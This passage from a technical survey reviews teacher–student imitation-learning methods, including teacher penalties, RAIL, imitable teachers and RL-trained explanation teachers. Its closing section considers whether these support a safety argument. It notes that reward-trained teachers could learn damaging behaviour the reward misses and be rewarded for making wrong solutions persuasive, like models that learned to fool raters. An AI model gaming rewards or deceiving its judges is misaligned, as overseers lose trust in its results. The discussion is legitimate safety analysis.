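where $r$ is the ordinary task reward and the average runs over situations that the teacher reaches. This resembles the KL penalty for leaving a reference policy, except that the reference policy is now the student. The teacher loses reward whenever it enters a situation where the student would act differently. Training also pushes the teacher's actions directly towards the student's.

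A known bound motivates the penalty. If the average divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ and no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, then

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_S) \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the two totals can't differ by more than 200 anyway, so the bound adds nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.00005. It gives a reason to try the penalty but doesn't predict how much the penalty will help.

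The first test was a grid with a maze in the middle and a safe path through the maze, with lava on either side. The teacher could tell path from lava, but the student could not. If the path turns left or right at random, the student can best imitate the teacher by picking a side at random, and the divergence at that turn is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This exceeds the 0.5 reward for stepping on a new path cell, so a teacher under the full penalty does better by avoiding the maze. The trained teacher walked around it, and its student reached the goal in every test run. Students of ordinary teachers tried to follow them through the maze and failed.

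In the second test, a simulated quadrotor had to fly past pillars. Ordinary teachers, which received the pillars' positions, succeeded in more than 98% of runs without pointing the camera where they were going. Their students often couldn't see the pillars, and succeeded in 5% of runs after behaviour cloning and 8% after DAgger. The adapted teacher learned to turn the camera in the direction of flight, and its student succeeded in 46% of runs. But the same system without the adaptation reached 38%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design, such as the final network layer that teacher and student shared. The remaining eight percentage points are weak evidence that the adaptation helped, because each version was trained only three times.

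The third test gives clearer support. A robot arm had to open a drawer, but the arm could block the camera's view of the handle. Adapted teachers kept the handle visible, in one case by reaching for it from above. The student's success rate was 88% with adaptation and 61% without it. Across four different weights on the penalty, the success rate ranged from 77% to 95%. Every teacher opened the drawer every time, and the adapted teachers earned more reward than the others, so adapting to the student did not make them worse at this task.

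### Removing the teacher's private information

A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, and the teacher will then still use information the student lacks. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, instead try to keep that information from reaching the teacher's policy. Two encoder networks turn the teacher's and the student's observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the two lists match when the observations come from the same moment and differ when they come from different moments. Only information that both observations contain helps with this, so the lists tend to leave out the rest. Reinforcement learning then trains a single policy on the teacher's lists, and the student later uses the same policy with its own lists.

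In the Corners task, an agent starts in the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and must reach one corner, chosen at random. Only the teacher's observation shows which one. An ordinary teacher walks there in four steps, and its student can't tell which way to go. An agent without that information can instead visit the corners in turn, which takes 16 steps on average and 28 at most, within the limit of 60. In the TunnelVision task, the teacher sees all the cells around it, while the student sees only the three in front and has to turn to find obstacles. In CollectHealth, the agent collects objects, and QuarterCheetah is a simulated running task in which the student's images are partly masked.

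The table gives the students' success rates, or their scores in the running task:

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Messikommer and colleagues' penalty | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

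RAIL's students came within one percentage point of their teachers in the first three tasks, and within 117 points in the running task. With the penalty method, the gaps were 56, 21 and 44 percentage points, and 242 points in the running task. The penalty also lowered the teachers' success rates from 100% to between 93% and 95%, and the running teacher's score from 2,187 to 963. RAIL's running teacher scored 2,628, more than a teacher with full information. Mammadov and colleagues ran the penalty method themselves. Messikommer and colleagues found no such loss with the drawer, so the loss probably depends on the task and the weight of the penalty.

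The last row of the table shows that in the two simplest tasks, a student that practised without a teacher did as well as RAIL's, so imitation was unnecessary there. The table counts only successes, so it doesn't show the time that an adapted teacher loses by visiting the wrong corners first.

To check that the encoders had removed the private information, the experimenters trained another network to read the target corner from the teacher's list. It was right 25.4% of the time, about the 25% expected by chance, but it could always read the agent's position. When the experimenters let reinforcement learning adjust the encoders, the teacher still succeeded every time in Corners, but the student's success rate fell to 28%. Maximising reward had brought the private information back because that information helped the teacher.

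RAIL has no proof that its encoders remove all the information the student lacks. It also needs the teacher's and student's observations of the same moment, which a simulator can easily supply. Filtering what a human demonstrator sees is harder, although a person who controls a robot through its own camera sees nearly what the robot sees.

### Two conditions for an imitable teacher

A teacher can have the right information and still be hard to copy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, describe their entry in a simulated robot competition, where they competed as Team Friday and came second of 16 teams. Their teacher was a hand-written program with access to the simulator's exact state. The student was a small network that received camera images, joint positions and an instruction, with no memory of earlier moments. The teacher almost always succeeded,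 but its first students often failed. The team calls a teacher imitable if it meets two conditions:

1. Its action is a stable function of what the student observes, so situations that the student can't tell apart get the same action.
2. Its margins are larger than the student's errors, so its behaviour still succeeds from the situations that the student reaches.

Some failures came from the teacher's pauses. The teacher sometimes held still for up to 25 steps to let the arm settle, and the student executed eight actions at a time before looking again. Nothing in the images marked the end of a pause, so the student saw a motionless arm, held still for eight steps, saw the same image and held still again. One version failed all 240 attempts at inserting a letter-shaped peg into its slot, usually because it held the peg in place until time ran out. Limiting pauses to three steps and removing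 an unnecessary wait before the gripper opened solved the problem.

When pushing a switch, the teacher always started 4 cm away from it, so its demonstrations fitted both "push for 4 cm" and "push as far as the switch". The student learned the first rule, which failed when it started from slightly the wrong place. The team then varied the starting distance between 2.5 and 7 cm, which forced the student to use the image. With this change and shorter pauses, the student's successes rose from 439 to 497 in 500 attempts, although the new training set was also twice as large.

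The team also had the teacher take over when the student got into trouble, much as in DAgger. At first, the teacher began these corrections by raising the arm 2 cm, whereas in ordinary demonstrations it moved the arm straight down to grasp the peg. The student therefore learned opposite actions for similar images. In 48 of 83 failures, it hovered at the height where the two tendencies balanced. After the team changed the corrections to start from the arm's current height and added another round of them, the number of attempts in which the student never grasped the peg fell from 88 to 11 out of 480.

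In letter insertion, the hardest of the five tasks, the student's official score rose from 0.44 to 0.82 with the same network and 32% more training examples, and eventually to 0.88. The extra data doesn't explain the whole rise, because in the team's own tests one revision raised successes from 34 to 61 out of 80 with 6% fewer examples. But Team Friday warn that they introduced several fixes together. The new versions also included fresh corrections of the student's own mistakes, so the scores don't separate the benefit of a teacher the student can imitate from that of training on situations the student got itself into.

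### Explanations for a student model

Mix Distillation responds to the small model learnability gap by changing the mixture of solutions that a small model copies. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train the teacher itself to write for a student. The teacher receives a question $q$ and its correct solution $s$, and writes an explanation $t$ that connects them. Its reward is

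$$r = U - \lambda V$$

$$U = \operatorname*{mean}_i\,\ln p_i + \alpha\,\min_i\,\ln p_i \qquad V = \operatorname*{mean}_j\,d_j + \alpha\,\max_j\,d_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the student gives to token $i$ of the correct solution after reading the question and the explanation, so $U$ measures how well the explanation leads the student to the solution. At each token $j$ of the explanation, $d_j$ is the KL divergence KL(teacher ‖ student), where the teacher has the solution and the student has only the question and the explanation so far. $V$ measures how implausible the explanation is to the student, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are weights. The minimum and maximum ensure that a single step the student can't follow still counts in a long explanation.

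Without $V$, the teacher could get a high reward by just repeating the solution. The student would then give the solution a high probability but learn no method for other questions. $V$ penalises this, because a student that has read only the question wouldn't expect the solution to appear immediately. Unlike a reward for correct answers, this reward can also rank explanations before the teacher can solve any of the problems.

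Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned students on its explanations. They compared these students with others that learned the same problems from solutions by DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, after another model had tidied them up. The figures are average scores on a mathematics competition, a broader mathematics test and a set of graduate-level science questions:

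| Student's parameters | Training examples | Before training | R1's solutions | Adapted teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1,000 | 39.17 | 42.37 | 47.43 |
| 7 billion | 17,000 | 39.17 | 46.60 | 49.50 |
| 32 billion | 1,000 | 53.23 | 65.60 | 71.37 |
| 32 billion | 17,000 | 53.23 | 71.47 | 73.23 |

The adapted teacher did better in every row, but the leads with 17,000 examples are small. One extra correct answer in the 30-problem competition adds 1.1 points to the average. Each student of the adapted teacher solved exactly one more competition problem than its counterpart taught by R1, which accounts for 1.1 points of a 2.9-point lead in one case and a 1.8-point lead in the other.

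The comparison also changes more than the reward, since the adapted teacher is given the solution and R1 had to find it. Cetin and colleagues isolated the reward better in another experiment. Before their teacher's reinforcement learning began, they had it write 16 explanations for each question and ranked them by the reward. They then trained 16 students, one on all the top-ranked explanations, one on all the second-ranked, and so on. The students' results followed the ranking closely, with a correlation above 0.89, so the reward does identify explanations that teach better. Those explanations may be good for almost any student, because the 32-billion-parameter students also benefited even though the reward came from a 7-billion-parameter one.

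*VISTA* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets a teacher adapt while its student learns. It starts from on-policy distillation with two copies of one model, where the teacher also receives a worked solution. This teacher may give high probability to phrases like "the reference solution shows", which are useless to a student without the reference. *VISTA* therefore also trains the teacher to move towards the student's probabilities, but only on answers that a checker accepts, and only at the few tokens where the two sets of probabilities differ most.

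With 8-billion-parameter models, adapting the teacher to the student raised the average score on three mathematics competitions from 64.8% to 66.9%, about two problems in 90. Smaller models gained 0.6 and 0.7 points. The score also depended on which of the student's answers the teacher adapted to. Adapting on all of them gave 65.8%, while adapting only on rejected answers gave 64.5%, slightly worse than no adaptation. Adapting at every token also did worse than adapting at 16 or 32, perhaps because it removed too much of what the student could learn from the teacher. These results fit Christiano's rule that Hugh may imitate Arthur only in ways that accomplish the task.

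### Corrections in the student's own style

A teacher can also keep its decisions and adapt only how it writes about them. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to teach small models to carry out tasks on websites. At each step, the models write their reasoning, a plan and notes for later steps, and then choose an action such as a click. The method has four stages:

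1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's successful runs.
2. Let the student attempt the training tasks, and collect its failures.
3. Have the teacher read each failed run and find the first mistake.
4. From that step on, have the teacher rewrite what the student wrote and did, in the style of the student's own successful runs.

The last stage deals with a problem that appeared when the teacher wrote in its own style. The student gave very low probability to the wording of the teacher's reasoning, but much higher probability to its actions. Ordinary fine-tuning would therefore have mostly trained the student on the teacher's wording instead of its decisions. Ishmam and Marino give more weight to sentences that make the corrected action more likely. They also use a KL penalty that keeps the student's reasoning close to its earlier style but leaves its actions free to change.

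On the version of the websites used in training, a student with 4 billion parameters completed 41.1% of test tasks, compared with 30.4% under the best alternative method. For two other students, the gains over the best alternative were 8.1 and 5.5 percentage points. When GPT-5.5 wrote the corrections in its own style, the 4-billion-parameter student completed 33.0% of the tasks. That drop of about eight points is roughly twice its standard error, so the evidence that style matters is suggestive but not conclusive. When the student rephrased the teacher's corrections, it completed only 25.9%, probably because the rephrasing damaged the reasoning.

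The teacher's ability mattered about as much as the style. With the same prompts and examples, a student given corrections from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 33.3% of the tasks, and one given corrections from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 26.9%. Most of the gap between teacher and student remained after adaptation. GPT-5.5 itself completed about 71% of the tasks. On live websites, every student completed fewer than 8%.

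### Can people adapt their demonstrations?

People often demonstrate the same task in different ways. To put a nut on a peg, one person may move a robot arm across the table and then down to the nut, while another moves it down and then across. Both ways work, and each person may be consistent. But a learner given both kinds of demonstration gets different actions for the same situation, which violates the first condition for an imitable teacher.

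Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, measured how well each new action fits what the robot has already learned. They trained five networks on existing demonstrations. If the networks largely agree about what to do in a situation, the situation counts as familiar, and the new action's score is

$$M = 1 - \min\!\left(\frac{(\text{predicted action} - \text{new action})^2}{\lambda},\ 1\right)$$

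where $\lambda$ sets how much difference to tolerate. An action at half the maximum tolerated distance scores 0.75. If the networks disagree, the situation is new to the robot and any action scores 1. The measure therefore discourages people from contradicting earlier lessons but lets them add new ones.

They first used the score to filter recorded demonstrations. In a task with a square nut, the robot succeeded in 38.7% of trials after learning from one skilled person. Adding the least compatible person's demonstrations lowered this to 27.3%, and removing the low-scoring actions raised it to 37.3%. In a task with a hammer and a drawer, similar additions lowered the success rate from 24.7% to 4.0%, and filtering didn't help.

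The other approach helped people adapt while they demonstrated. Participants watched five examples in the existing style and then controlled the robot, while an indicator showed green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. The system rejected a demonstration if more than 5% of it was incompatible. It then showed the person the three worst stretches next to an earlier demonstration of a similar situation. Across two simulated tasks and a food-plating task on a real robot arm, demonstrations collected this way raised success rates by up to 25%, while new demonstrations collected without feedback could lower success rates by 20%.

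The indicator gives people some of the information Hugh would need from Eva. But the participants in Gandhi and colleagues' study adapted to an earlier demonstrator's style, not to the robot's limits. If that demonstrator had used a method the robot couldn't copy, the indicator would have steered everyone else towards the same method.

In more recent studies, people respond to the robot more directly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants guided a robot arm by hand and tried to demonstrate only what the robot didn't understand. The study compared requests in which the robot only asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would move, or explained which part of the task it didn't understand. This is closer to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning than to meeting halfway, because the person is trying to correct the robot's idea of the goal.

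Most studies of how easily non-experts can teach robots take place in a laboratory with a robotics expert present. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026), care providers taught a robot assistive tasks in a home over several visits, without live help from an expert. They received training beforehand and feedback that adapted to their demonstrations. For a teacher and learner to adapt to each other outside the laboratory, the teacher would need similar support.

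### Do these results support the safety claim?

Christiano's safety argument on Arbital depends on only Hugh choosing actions for their results. In the quadrotor, drawer and RAIL experiments, reinforcement learning chose them instead. If the task reward left out damage to the drawer, a teacher could learn to wrench it open. Adapting the teacher to the student would favour ways of wrenching that the student could copy, and the student would learn one of them. The adaptation keeps the teacher's behaviour close to the student's, but it doesn't keep either close to what a person would do.

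Cetin and colleagues' teacher has a related weakness, because its reward depends on how probable the student finds the solution that the teacher was given. If that solution were wrong, the teacher would be rewarded for making it convincing, much like the models that learned to persuade human raters. The experiments used problems with known solutions, so they don't show how often this would happen.

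Team Friday's teacher is closer to Christiano's scheme in this respect. People wrote the program, studied the student's failures and revised the demonstrations by hand, so the teacher's behaviour did not come from a search for reward. Gandhi and colleagues' demonstrators were also people. But neither learner was rewarded for fooling a judge, whereas Arthur is. These studies also measured how often the student succeeded, not whether it succeeded in ways a person would reject. A test of the safety claim would have to give the learner harmful ways to fool the judge and count how often it used them.
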